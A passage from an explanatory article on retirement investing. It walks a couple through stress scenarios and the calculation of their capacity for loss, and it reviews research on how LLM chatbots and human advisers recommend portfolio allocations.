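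Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers suggests that sharing a model and selling at the same time are separate problems. With one company handling about 80% of chatbot use, the agents' opinions were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients they served. But these opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while sales across the whole market came from automatic rules, such as halving a client's investments after a 15% loss. Spreading clients among more AI companies barely affected these sales. Varying the rules, trading more slowly and limiting how much agents could trade at once cut the most severe selling by 63%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how far each sale moves prices.

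The wider choice of scenarios is useful to the couple, because a household that prepares for the same crash as its neighbours is still better off than one that prepares for nothing. They are less likely to miss the same risks as other households if they write their own list before they see the tool's, because the tool can't account for the loan guarantee unless they mention it. They should also avoid selling automatically after a fixed loss, since other people's agents may be selling at the same moment and pushing the price down.

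### A procedure for the couple

1. **The couple state what must not happen.** They might write that their savings must never fall below 500,000 dollars in today's money before they are 75. A statement like this gives the tool something to test, whereas "we don't want to lose too much" doesn't.
2. **The tool proposes many causes.** The couple can ask for at least 30, including sudden and slow ones, personal ones, combinations of two or three, and some that have never happened. They should ask what chain of events leads from each cause to the loss. At this stage they should leave out examples, which could narrow the list, and ignore any probabilities the tool offers.
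3. **The couple choose which scenarios count and record why.** They should set the size of each shock themselves, using past episodes as a guide, and keep scenarios that would do serious damage and that a different allocation could help with. If they reject a scenario only because it is unpleasant to think about, that will be obvious when they try to write down the reason.
4. **The tool calculates the results.** It runs each chosen scenario on the current portfolio and on several alternatives, and the couple work one out by hand.

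The record for their current portfolio might look like this.

| Scenario | Savings left | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares fall 57%, as in 2007 to 2009, and bonds hold | $601,000 | Keep | It happened during their working lives |
| Shares fall 49%, bonds fall 20%, and they repay $100,000 of their daughter's loan | $497,000 | Keep | Each part is believable, and a recession could cause all three |
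| Prices rise 7% a year for ten years while the portfolio stays level | $508,000 in today's money | Keep | Moving everything into bonds could make it worse |
| Shares fall 85%, as in 1929 to 1932, and bonds hold | $405,000 | Keep | They have no pension large enough to live on |
| All financial markets close permanently | Nothing they could use | Reject | No split between shares and bonds would help |

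Another couple could reasonably reject the fourth scenario, perhaps because they would sell a second home if it happened. They should also write down their reason and what would change their minds, such as having already sold the home for something else.

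## Working out how much loss a person can bear

In their scenarios, the couple used 500,000 dollars as a placeholder for the level their savings must never fall below. To replace it, they have to work out their risk capacity, which takes a list of facts, one line of algebra and two assumptions they must choose themselves. An AI tool can do the algebra and collect many of the facts.

### What the rules require

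European and British rules treat the ability to bear a loss and the willingness to risk one as separate facts about a client, and an adviser has to establish both.

MiFID II is the EU's directive on investment services. In its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), ESMA, the EU's markets authority, places a client's "ability to bear losses" under financial situation and "risk tolerance" under investment objectives. An adviser can check a client's financial situation against documents, but has to ask the client about objectives. ESMA wants firms to ask for facts and figures on both. They should ask about regular income and outstanding loans rather than whether clients believe they have enough money to invest, and how large a loss clients would accept over a given period rather than whether they feel comfortable with risk.

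The FCA's rule keeps the FSA's test that a client be "able financially to bear any related investment risks". FCA staff check advisers' files using its *Instructions for Retirement Income Advice Assessment Tool (RIAAT)*, which describe risk tolerance as the client's "emotive response" to taking risk and capacity as an "objective numbers-based assessment" of whether the client can afford to lose money. If an adviser has recorded only one of the two, the reviewer must mark the information as missing.

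The guidance that the FCA inherited from the FSA tells advisers to consider whether a loss would have a "materially detrimental effect" on the client's standard of living. The couple could still pay for food and heating after a crash but live much worse than before. *Risk Capacity and Capacity for Loss*, from the risk-profiling software supplier Oxford Risk, points out that this test is only one part of the risk a person can afford to take. The difference between the two is large for someone with thirty years of wages ahead, but small for this couple, who will live on the investments.

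US rules don't list capacity for loss separately. The eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the federal rule for brokers, includes "financial situation and needs", "liquidity needs" and "risk tolerance" in a customer's profile. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* adds current income, assets and debts, and marital status. An adviser can work out capacity from these facts, but American clients may have to ask for the calculation.

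When an adviser lacks the necessary facts, the FCA's rules forbid a recommendation, ESMA says firms cannot advise, and SEC staff say advisers should generally decline. A general-purpose chatbot has no such duty, so the couple have to apply the rule themselves.

How many facts are needed depends on the question. The final rules in the FCA's *PS26/27* (2026) make it easier for British firms to give advice of limited scope. From 2 June 2027, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026), firms can make recommendations on a specific need without assessing a client's entire finances. Under the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, firms should consider what information is relevant to the advice. Someone asking where to put a spare 5,000 dollars may not need to discuss their health. The couple are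 asking about all the money they will live on, so nearly everything is relevant.

### Collecting the facts

The couple can go through nine items in order.

| Item | What a tool can read from records | What only the couple know or must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Essential spending | A year of bank and card payments | Which payments they could never stop |
| Secure income | Pension statements and forecasts | When to start each pension |
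| Debts and their dates | Balances, interest rates, final payments | Loans they have guaranteed, and promises to relatives |
| Cash reserve | Account balances | How many months of bills it should cover |
| Job security | Contracts and payslips | Whether a crash would also threaten their jobs |
| Dependants | Regular transfers to relatives | Who might need help later, and whether they would give it |
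| Health | Medical bills and premiums | Diagnoses, family history, and the age to plan for |
| Insurance | Policies, limits and exclusions | Which risks they are prepared to carry themselves |
| What could be cut or postponed | The cost of travel, cars and repairs | What they would really give up |

The first item takes the most judgement. The FCA sorts spending into three types. The basic cost of living includes food, utility bills and rent, which a client would find extremely hard to reduce. Lifestyle spending, such as holidays and a cleaner, could be cut in theory, but many people would not want to. Discretionary spending is what a client could stop at any time. A tool can sort a year of payments into these types in a few minutes, and will probably catch the insurance premium that the couple forget because it comes once a year. It shouldn't fill gaps with what an average retired couple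 spends. The FCA tells its reviewers that generic figures are unlikely to be enough by themselves.

The couple should subtract their secure income from their essential spending, which leaves 36,000 dollars for the portfolio to provide. They need their own pension forecasts, because a typical figure can be badly wrong. In Britain, only 52% of people aged 65 to 69 qualified for the full new state pension in May 2023. The couple should also be wary of counting an inheritance, since the relative may spend the money or leave it to someone else.

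For each debt, a person needs to know the date of the final payment and how old they will be on that date. If they have an interest-only mortgage, they also need a plan for repaying the amount borrowed.

Job security matters for the year the couple have left at work. A mortgage broker could lose both wages and savings in one crash, while a nurse's job depends much less on the stock market. If they had to stop work a year early, they would take another 36,000 dollars out of their savings.

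The remaining facts are easy to miss because they don't appear on any bill. When one partner dies, a pension may stop, but the cost of heating the house hardly changes, so a couple should do the calculation for each survivor as well as for both of them. Health information may also be missing. The FCA lets its reviewers assume that a client is in good health if nothing in the file suggests otherwise, and a tool may make the same assumption without showing it. Health insurance can change the spending figure too, since Americans who retire at 61 usually have to arrange their own cover until Medicare, the public scheme for older people, begins at 65.

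### From a floor to a limit on shares

The couple can now calculate their floor, the smallest portfolio that would still pay for their essentials. The floor is F ÷ w, where F is the essential spending the portfolio must cover each year and w is the sustainable withdrawal rate. That rate is the percentage of their savings they can withdraw in the first year without running out later, if they increase the amount with inflation each year.

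Next, let W be their wealth, s the proportion in shares and D the fall in shares they want to survive. If bonds keep their value, the fall leaves them with W × (1 − s × D). This must be at least as large as the floor:

> W × (1 − s × D) ≥ F ÷ w

Solving for s gives the most they can hold in shares:

> s ≤ (1 − F ÷ (w × W)) ÷ D

With a withdrawal rate of 4.5%, the floor is $36,000 ÷ 0.045, or $800,000. They can afford to lose $200,000, which is 20% of their savings. If shares might fall by half, they can hold 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 40%, of their savings in shares. The table shows the same calculation for other rates and for the three historical market falls they used.

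| Withdrawal rate | Floor | Limit if shares fall 35% | Limit if shares fall 50% | Limit if shares fall 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,200,000 | None possible | None possible | None possible |
| 4% | $900,000 | 29% | 20% | 12% |
| 4.5% | $800,000 | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| 5% | $720,000 | 80% | 56% | 33% |

They now hold 70% in shares, which is above every limit in the table except one. At a rate of 4.5%, a fall of 29% would take them below the floor, and the crash of early 2020 was deeper. The $500,000 placeholder was much too low for the start of retirement, because $36,000 is 7.2% of it.

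The arithmetic is simple, but the answer ranges from 12% to 57% between the two middle rows, entirely because of the couple's choice of w and D. Neither number can be found in their records. D depends on which crash they insist on surviving, and w, the withdrawal rate, depends on how long they expect to live, what they think their investments will earn and how much risk of running out of money they will accept.

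If returns were perfectly steady, there would be a formula for the rate:

> w = r ÷ ((1 + r) × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ))

Here r is the yearly return after inflation and n is the number of yearly withdrawals. For 35 withdrawals, from age 61 to 95, a return of 3% supports a withdrawal rate of about 4.5%, and a return of 2.1% supports about 4%. Lowering the assumed return by 0.9 percentage points, a difference too small for anyone to forecast over 35 years, therefore cuts the limit from 40% to 20% when shares fall by half.

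Professionals disagree by more than this. Thistle Initiatives' *TR24/1 Thematic Review*, a consultancy's summary of an FCA review, reports that British advice firms used guide rates of 3%, 4% and 5%, and that it wasn't always clear how they had chosen them. At 3%, the floor is higher than the couple's savings, so they would have to spend less or work longer. At 5%, they could hold 80% in shares and survive a 35% fall. The FCA expects a firm's rate to be reasonable and to suit the individual client, according to A&O Shearman's *FCA findings on retirement income advice*. If an AI tool uses 4% because that figure is common online, the couple should ask what return, how many years and what chance of failure it is based on.

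The limit is also sensitive to the facts. Each row below changes one fact in the case with a 4.5% rate and a 50% fall, where the limit was 40%.

| Change | New limit |
|---|---|
| Bonds fall by 10% in the same crash | 25% |
| The couple have to repay the $100,000 loan they guaranteed for their daughter | 20% |
| They find $3,000 a year of "essentials" they could do without | 53% |
| They discover a forgotten pension of $12,000 a year from age 67, adjusted for inflation | 79% |

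In the last row, the portfolio must provide 24,000 dollars a year for life, plus 12,000 dollars a year for the six years before the pension starts. The floor falls to about 605,000 dollars.

The formula can be too cautious because it assumes that share prices never recover faster than the steady return behind w. Some published withdrawal rates also allow for a crash just after retirement, so if the couple apply one of those to the money left after a crash, they are preparing for two crashes in a row. The formula can also be too optimistic, since bonds may fall too, as they did in 2022. The couple should treat the result as a rough limit and test it in their simulation.

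### Why early losses do the most damage

The formula puts the crash on the first day of retirement because, as the scenarios showed, an early loss does the most damage. Suppose a fund costs 100 dollars a unit and the couple sell 360 units a year to raise 36,000 dollars. If the price halves, they must sell 720 units to raise the same amount, and they gain nothing on the extra 360 units when the price recovers.

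If a portfolio lost 20%, 20% and 10% in three years of a decade and gained 10% in each of the other seven, all after inflation, 1,000,000 dollars left untouched would grow to about 1,122,000 dollars, whatever the order of the returns. The order matters to the couple because they withdraw 36,000 dollars at the start of each year.

| Order of returns | Left at 71 | Yearly income from then to 95 at a steady 3% |
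|---|---|---|
| The three losses come first | $593,000 | $33,000 |
| The three losses come last | $833,000 | $46,000 |

With the losses first, they can no longer pay for their essentials until 95, even though the average return was the same.

A crash can help people who are still saving, because they buy more units while prices are low. Many couples reach retirement having been through several crashes that did them no harm, and some that helped. That experience is a poor guide to how a crash will affect them once they start selling.

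A cash reserve helps, but less than people might hope. If the couple set aside 108,000 dollars and lived on it for the three bad years, they would have about 626,000 dollars at 71 instead of 593,000, ignoring interest on the cash. The reserve spares them from selling at low prices, but their remaining investments still fall in value.

At a steady 3%, the floor falls from about 800,000 dollars at 61 to about 570,000 at 75, because there are fewer years left to pay for. If their savings have held up, they can bear a larger percentage loss at 75 than at 61, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation every few years. An AI tool can do that in seconds once it has the list of facts.

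### What a floor in dollars leaves out

Suppose the couple hold 40% in shares and shares halve. They have 800,000 dollars left and are fine according to the formula, but they may not feel fine. They have lost 200,000 dollars in their first year without wages, and any further loss will put the essentials in danger. If they are frightened enough to sell everything, they will lock in the loss.

According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the FCA has recognised that people's tolerance can change when they stop saving and start drawing an income. Clarke Willmott, another law firm, advises asking clients how they feel about the security of their income and how they would feel about a loss that reduced it. The couple should answer separately. If capacity allows 40% in shares but one of them could only live with 25%, the lower figure is the safer limit, but a high tolerance wouldn't raise the limit above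 40%.

Family obligations are hard to include in a calculation of how much loss a couple can bear. The couple can enter a loan they guaranteed, since the bank could make them repay it. But they may feel just as bound to help a parent who needs care, or to take in their daughter after a divorce. The calculation leaves out these obligations unless the couple estimates what they would cost, and the two may disagree about whether to include them.

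A sum of money also doesn't show what losing it would change. In one file that the FCA criticised in a 2024 review of retirement advice, the adviser had discussed a possible fall in income but hadn't shown how it would affect the customer's standard of living. The adviser had also told the customer that there was a 95% chance of the money lasting until "average" life expectancy. Roughly half of people live longer than that, and the FCA couldn't tell whether the customer had understood this. An AI tool can help with this problem. The couple could ask it to use their bank statements to list what they would have to stop doing if they lost 5,000 dollars a year, and then see how they feel about the list.

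### Whether a tool could do this better

The FCA describes risk capacity as an objective assessment based on numbers, which suits a computer quite well even though the subject is personal. People are not especially good at it. In its 2024 review, the FCA assessed 67 client files from firms that advise on retirement income, whose professionals have a legal duty to get it right. The assessment of capacity was incomplete in nine files, of which five had no assessment and four had one that didn't match the customer's circumstances. The FCA also found that 15 files lacked the information needed to judge the advice. It didn't choose the files at random, so the rates may not hold for the whole market.

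A tool with access to every account could avoid many of these failures. It would not skip the calculation, and it could compare stated spending with the money that actually left the accounts and repeat the work each month. ESMA's warning against relying on what clients believe about their own finances, if anything, supports using such a tool. In October 2025, Katanich reported in *Personal finance and AI* that EU rules allow firms to use AI to analyse a client's financial situation, although no publicly available AI tool was authorised to give investment advice.

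A tool that can read the couple's accounts may still ignore what it reads. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) found that most of the OpenAI models it tested based their suggested portfolios largely on stated risk tolerance and made little use of income. The couple should therefore have the tool run the formula as code, as they did for past losses, instead of asking it for a recommendation.

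The records have gaps. A loan guarantee doesn't appear on the couple's bank statement until the lender demands the money. A week-old diagnosis may not be in the records yet, and a promise to a brother may never have been written down. ESMA says that when firms use a client's past trades to fill in answers, they must let the client correct those answers. The couple should likewise check and correct everything the tool has collected, looking mainly for what is missing.

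Members of a household with good records don't have to calculate their capacity for loss themselves, and an AI tool will probably do it better. They still have to supply any information the accounts don't show, choose how severe a crash they want to be able to survive and what chance of running out of money they will accept, and decide which spending is essential.

That last decision can matter more than the others. Suppose the couple spend another 12,000 dollars a year visiting their grandchildren. A tool can find every flight and hotel bill and will probably label them as travel. If the couple regard the visits as something they could stop, they can hold up to 40% in shares and survive a 50% fall at a 4.5% withdrawal rate. If they regard the visits as essential, the portfolio must provide 48,000 dollars a year, the floor rises to about 1,067,000 dollars, and they have no capacity for loss.

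## What AI tools do when asked for the allocation itself

The couple could skip most of this work, describe themselves to a chatbot and ask how much to hold in shares. Testing the reply is harder than testing a drawdown calculation, because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. Ross and Lo point out that reasonable advisers disagree about the right portfolio for a given client. Researchers have instead examined which facts change the advice and whether it stays the same when the client's circumstances haven't changed. They have also compared it with economic theory and human professionals' advice.

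### Which facts change the advice

Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from 15,000 to 920,000 dollars and one of four levels of stated risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads each characteristic across its whole range and keeps the characteristics almost unrelated to one another. Older clients in the sample are no richer than younger ones, so income can't explain advice that changes with age. Four OpenAI models then built a portfolio for every client from the same list of 20 products.

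Ross and Lo fitted surrogate models to find out what influenced the recommended portfolios. A surrogate is a simple statistical model that predicts an LLM's recommendation from the client's profile. If it predicts well, researchers can examine it to learn which facts the LLM responds to. The surrogate for GPT-4o explained 88% of the variation in how much GPT-4o put into shares.

Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight in most models. Their detailed results for shares are slightly lower for the two larger GPT-5.4 models.

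| Model | Weight of risk tolerance, no web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

They also calculated a single number for how unevenly a model weighs the facts:

> concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Each s is one fact's fraction of the total weight, and k is the number of facts. The concentration would be 0.1 if ten facts counted equally and 1 if one fact decided everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, nearly all of it from risk tolerance, which had a weight of 0.882 and so contributed 0.778 (0.882 squared). In GPT-5.4, risk tolerance contributed only 0.31. The newer models therefore use more of what the client tells them, although one answer still counts for more than everything else combined.

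Web search helped only to a limited extent. The models almost never searched when it was optional, so Ross and Lo required it. Searching cut the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash recommendations from 82% to 42%, but it had much less effect on share recommendations, and in GPT-5.4 Mini the weight rose. It also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike. Without search, any two clients of GPT-5.4 had roughly 53% of their money in the same products, compared with about 60% with search. Ross and Lo suspect that searching draws the models towards the same currently popular products.

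Another result suggests that the models were using rules of thumb. Without search, 89% to 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of five. A figure worked out from a client's savings and spending would rarely be so round, though human advisers round their figures too.

### Whether relying on risk tolerance is a fault

There is a respectable argument that risk tolerance should dominate. In the textbook formula that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, the best proportion to hold in shares is:

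> s = (μ − r) ÷ (γ × σ²)

Here μ − r is the expected return on shares above that of a safe investment, σ is the volatility of shares, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If shares are expected to return 4 percentage points more than a safe investment, with a volatility of 16%, an investor with a γ of 3 should hold 52% in shares and one with a γ of 6 should hold 26%. Only γ differs between investors, so someone with 10,000 dollars and someone with ten million should hold the same percentage in shares if they dislike risk equally.

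In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 LLMs to suggest portfolios for 64 investor profiles and concluded that the models can generally give suitable advice. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate.

But Merton's formula assumes investors can cut their spending whenever their wealth falls. The couple can't cut their essentials, so their capacity for loss matters too. Fieberg and colleagues' profiles differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience. None of these measures capacity, so the study could show that the models respond to a client's willingness to take risk, but not that they stay within what the client can afford to lose.

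Ross and Lo varied income, savings and debt, and found that these had little influence on the recommended shareholdings. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, reports a similar result. It put one portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's own language, and found that they did not account for the household's balance sheet even when the question stated it.

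Ross and Lo's percentages depend on their sample, and a sample of real households might give somewhat different ones. Because Ross and Lo kept the clients' characteristics unrelated to one another, some clients are people an adviser would rarely meet, such as a 25-year-old with millions in savings and a tiny income. They also tested only OpenAI's models, none of them from the latest generation.

### Asking the same person twice

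If one answer largely determines the advice, the stability of that answer matters. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" risks to none. Among the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

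The researchers then drew 800 of these households and described each one twice to seven current models. Both descriptions used the 2007 values for age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. They differed only in the risk answer, which came from 2007 in one and 2009 in the other. The researchers also sent some prompts twice unchanged to see how much the advice varied by chance. The table shows the average change in the recommended percentage of shares, in percentage points.

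| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For clients aged 60 and over whose answer changed, each level of change moved the advice by about 25 points. If one of the couple ticked the next box along, the models would typically move about 250,000 dollars between shares and other investments, although nothing about the couple's finances had changed. Younger clients changed their answers more often, and the models moved their advice further when they did, partly because the models limit how much older clients hold in shares.

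The result held under several changes to the test. Telling the models they had a legal duty to act in the client's best interest made little difference, as did writing the profile in the client's own words. To rule out the 2008 financial crisis as the cause, Bakshi and colleagues also used a European study that asked 171 people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then asked them again six months later in calmer times. In that test, the advice still changed by 11 to 18 points.

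They also described 100 households eleven times each, once for every rating from 0 to 10. The models recommended holding 48 to 72 percentage points more in shares at a rating of 10 than at 0, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. Real households with the same facts held, on average, only between 26% and 37% in shares across the whole scale. This difference doesn't prove the models wrong, since many real households leave their portfolios alone for years.

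The small differences between answers to identical prompts may understate the variation users see, because Bakshi and colleagues gave the models tidy profiles and asked for a single number. Choukhmane and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reply in prose to the messages from their survey, then used a second model to convert the replies into figures. When they repeated this five times for each person, the recommended shareholding typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and most of the variation came from the advice rather than the conversion. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question can therefore expect the figure to vary by several points even if the question stays the same.

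### How much should the advice move?

Advice should respond to a real change of attitude, so a swing of 15 points is not automatically a fault. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much movement is justified with classical test theory, a method from psychology that treats an answer as a true attitude plus random error. The best estimate of the attitude lies between the answer a client gave and the answer that the client's other facts would predict:

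> estimated attitude = p + λ × (a − p)
>
> λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here a is the answer given and p is the answer predicted from age, income and the other facts. The question's reliability, ρ, is the proportion of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. R² is the proportion that those facts predict. In the US survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.33.

Suppose the facts predict an answer of 2 on the four-level scale and the client says 3. The estimate of the client's attitude is then 2.33. If the client says 2 the next time, the estimate falls to 2. Because the estimate has changed by only a third of a level, the advice should change by about a third as much as it would if the answer were perfectly reliable.

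To apply this, the researchers needed to know how each model would respond to a perfectly reliable answer, so they added a line to the prompt saying that answers to this question are very reliable. Five of the seven models responded almost exactly as they had without the line, which suggests that they had already been treating the answer as very reliable. The two Claude models had been discounting it a little. By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the reliability of the answer justified.

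That figure rests on five assumptions. The first two are that the random error is unrelated to the client's true attitude and to the other facts. The third is that the advice rises linearly with the answer. The fourth is that the correlation between the two interviews measures reliability. The fifth, which Bakshi and colleagues say they can't verify, is that a model given the extra line treats the answer as fully reliable.

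The fourth assumption is also doubtful, because some people surely became more cautious between 2007 and 2009. If so, the question is more reliable than it looks and the models' error is smaller. With ρ at 0.57, the value from the six-month study, the models moved 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as they should have. With ρ at 0.8, higher than in any repeat test of a single question that the researchers know of, six models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they should have, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved about the right amount. The swings don't depend on any of these assumptions, so the couple should expect them whether or not they count as excessive.

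### A warning and a question

Bakshi and colleagues added a line warning the models that about four in ten people choose a different statement when asked again. This reduced the average swing by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models, but it also moved the advice for all clients towards a middling portfolio. For clients who had refused to take any risk, the average recommended allocation to shares rose from 4% to 22%. The models gave less weight to the risk answer and more to the client's age.

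Whether 22% is better than 4% depends on the client. Someone who ticked the most cautious box in a bad week might be glad of the correction, but someone who meant it could reasonably complain that the adviser had ignored a clear instruction. A single answer doesn't give the model enough information to distinguish between these clients.

When the researchers added clients' answers to three questions about specific investments, such as how likely they would be to put a tenth of their income in a growth fund, the advice became more cautious for everyone. For most models, though, it was not detectably steadier relative to how much it differed between clients.

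Asking the client about the change worked much better than the warning. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the prompt showed the client's previous answer and a new answer one level away. When the models advised immediately, the change moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. In another version, the adviser first asked one fixed question about the change. If the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, the advice was 1.9 points from where it would have been without the slip. If the client said that the change was deliberate, the advice moved slightly further than it had without the question. The warning halved the response to real changes of mind as well as to mistakes.

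This is a best case, because the scripted clients answered clearly and the researchers supplied the question, which a chatbot may not ask on its own. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested LLM advisers in conversation. According to Ross and Lo's summary, the LLMs matched human advisers at drawing out clients' preferences, but failures occurred when they got those preferences wrong.

The couple can give the chatbot information before it asks. In Bakshi and colleagues' test, putting the question and the reply into a single message worked nearly as well as a conversation, so the information itself helped. Each of them could answer the risk question today and again in a month, without looking at the first answer. If the answers differ, they can work out why and put the explanation in the prompt.

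### Following the advice for a lifetime

The harm from a flawed recommendation may depend on whether later recommendations correct the flaw or repeat it. To measure the cumulative effect of following AI advice, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death, at 90 at the latest. For each simulated year, they took a message from a survey respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and had GPT-5.2 reply. The simulated person followed the advice exactly. The researchers then drew that year's market returns, pay rises and job losses at random before moving to the next year.

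Most people would have done better than they do now, at least by the standards of economic theory. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than 10,000 dollars. Nearly all the simulated people came to own shares and had passed 10,000 dollars by the age of 30. They held about 65% in shares on average, mostly in diversified funds, and reduced the proportion after about age 45. Cryptocurrency, gold and individual shares made up a few per cent of their wealth.

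The advice was much worse when circumstances changed. When a job loss cut income by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about half too, even for people with plenty of savings. According to economic theory, they should draw on their savings and hardly cut back, because the savings are there for emergencies. If one of the couple lost their job in the year before retirement, a chatbot might tell them to halve their spending when they could afford not to.

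GPT-5.2 also failed to rebalance. Choukhmane and colleagues measured this by comparing the actual change in each person's shareholding with the change that market movements alone would have caused. A slope of 0 means the investor fully reverses the effect of market movements, and a slope of 1 means the investor does nothing about it. The slope was 1.01 for GPT-5.2's advice and about 0.5 for real households in an earlier study, so the households did better than the model on this measure.

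Suppose the couple hold 70% in shares and share prices rise by half while bonds stay flat. Their shares are then worth 1,050,000 dollars out of 1,350,000, or 78%. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's tendency to advise people on where to put new savings instead of what to do with existing ones. The couple will have no new savings after they retire, so they need to ask explicitly what to sell.

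The researchers wrote a structured prompt that fixed some of these problems. It included all of the person's finances, the expected returns on each asset, and the tax and pension rules, and told the model to act as a professional trained in lifetime planning. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. The model also relied less on the rule of withdrawing no more than 4% of savings a year, which it had followed in 98% of cases with ordinary prompts. The structured prompt did not improve rebalancing. Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra showed the same strengths and weaknesses as GPT-5.2 with ordinary prompts.

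These results conflict with Ross and Lo's less than they first appear to. Someone with no shares and a long career ahead would gain from almost any sensible standard portfolio, and the models reliably recommend one. The couple already own shares and have saved a million dollars. They need a figure that takes account of their essential spending and lack of wages, and the models are weakest at adjusting for these.

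### How human advisers do on the same tests

In a study by Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy, 190 professional advisers and nine LLMs each chose one of seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the LLMs were more cautious than the advisers. They also tended to give different clients similar portfolios.

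In the researchers' projections, £100,000 invested for 20 years grew to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation (about 4.3% a year) and to about £189,100 under the most cautious LLM's (about 3.2% a year). But the human figure leaves out the adviser's fee. A typical fee of 1% a year reduces it to £190,300, almost the same as the LLM's, and with any fee above 1.03%, even the most cautious LLM's recommendation yields more.

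The comparison therefore depends on how the adviser charges. For the couple, an annual fee of 1% would start at $10,000, more than a quarter of what they spend on essentials. A single payment is much cheaper over time. If the investor in the study paid £2,000 at the start and nothing afterwards, the portfolio recommended by the human adviser would still grow to about £226,100.

The claim that the LLMs' caution added little safety may not apply to the couple. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) calculated in *Financial advice behavior*, an earlier version of the study, that choosing the next safer portfolio lowers expected return by about one percentage point a year and changes ten-year volatility by only about 0.35 points. For a wealthy client with decades to invest and no need to withdraw money, that seems too much return to give up for so small a change. But ten-year volatility is a poor measure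 of the couple's risk because it ignores how early a loss comes, so a portfolio that is too cautious for the clients in the study might suit the couple well.

LLMs also differ in how cautious they are. King's College London reports that some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and that one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' choices. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* similarly found that advice depended on which model the household asked, but hardly varied between the 21 countries it covered. The models' explanations mentioned local conditions, but the portfolios barely reflected them. The choice of chatbot can therefore affect how much risk a person is advised to take, though most people choose one without considering this.

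Human advisers bring their own preferences to their advice. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that advisers who held more in shares had clients who held more in shares, perhaps because clients pick advisers who think as they do. But advisers with riskier portfolios were also more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients, and client choice can't explain that, because the fictional clients were the same for every adviser. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) found that professionals adjusted their advice to the client's circumstances more than amateurs did, broadly as theory recommends, but also adjusted it more to their own income and dislike of risk.

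LLMs and human advisers thus seem to go wrong in different ways. In later work that Bakshi and colleagues cite, Rumpf's team found that an LLM's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as that of human advisers. A human adviser would probably pass on less of the random error in a client's answer. But lower sensitivity can also be a fault, since other research has found that advisers often give similar portfolios to clients who differ. Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that LLMs are worse than people, and nobody has run their test on human advisers, who would remember the client from the first time.

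The LLMs gave clients similar portfolios in one study and overreacted to differences between clients in another, probably because the two studies gave them different information. Bakshi and colleagues stated each client's risk tolerance outright, whereas Baeckström and Matkovskyy described the client's age, wealth, experience and way of life and asked the adviser to judge how much risk the client would take. The models appear to rely heavily on a stated preference when they have one and to default to a middling portfolio when they don't.

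The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) describes a study in which Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie compared ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard with professional bankers on a separate task, judging a client's attitude to risk from a description. Like Baeckström and Matkovskyy, they used only ten client cases, and both models are now obsolete. Comparisons this small can reveal a large average difference between people and LLMs, but they provide little evidence of how either would treat an unusual client.

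### No results from real clients

None of these studies measured what happened to real people who took an AI tool's advice. Ross and Lo used synthetic clients, and Baeckström and Matkovskyy used fictional ones. Bakshi and colleagues used the details of real households but did not give those households the advice, and they say that they did not measure harm. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated the effect of following the advice perfectly for life, which is different from the effect of receiving it.

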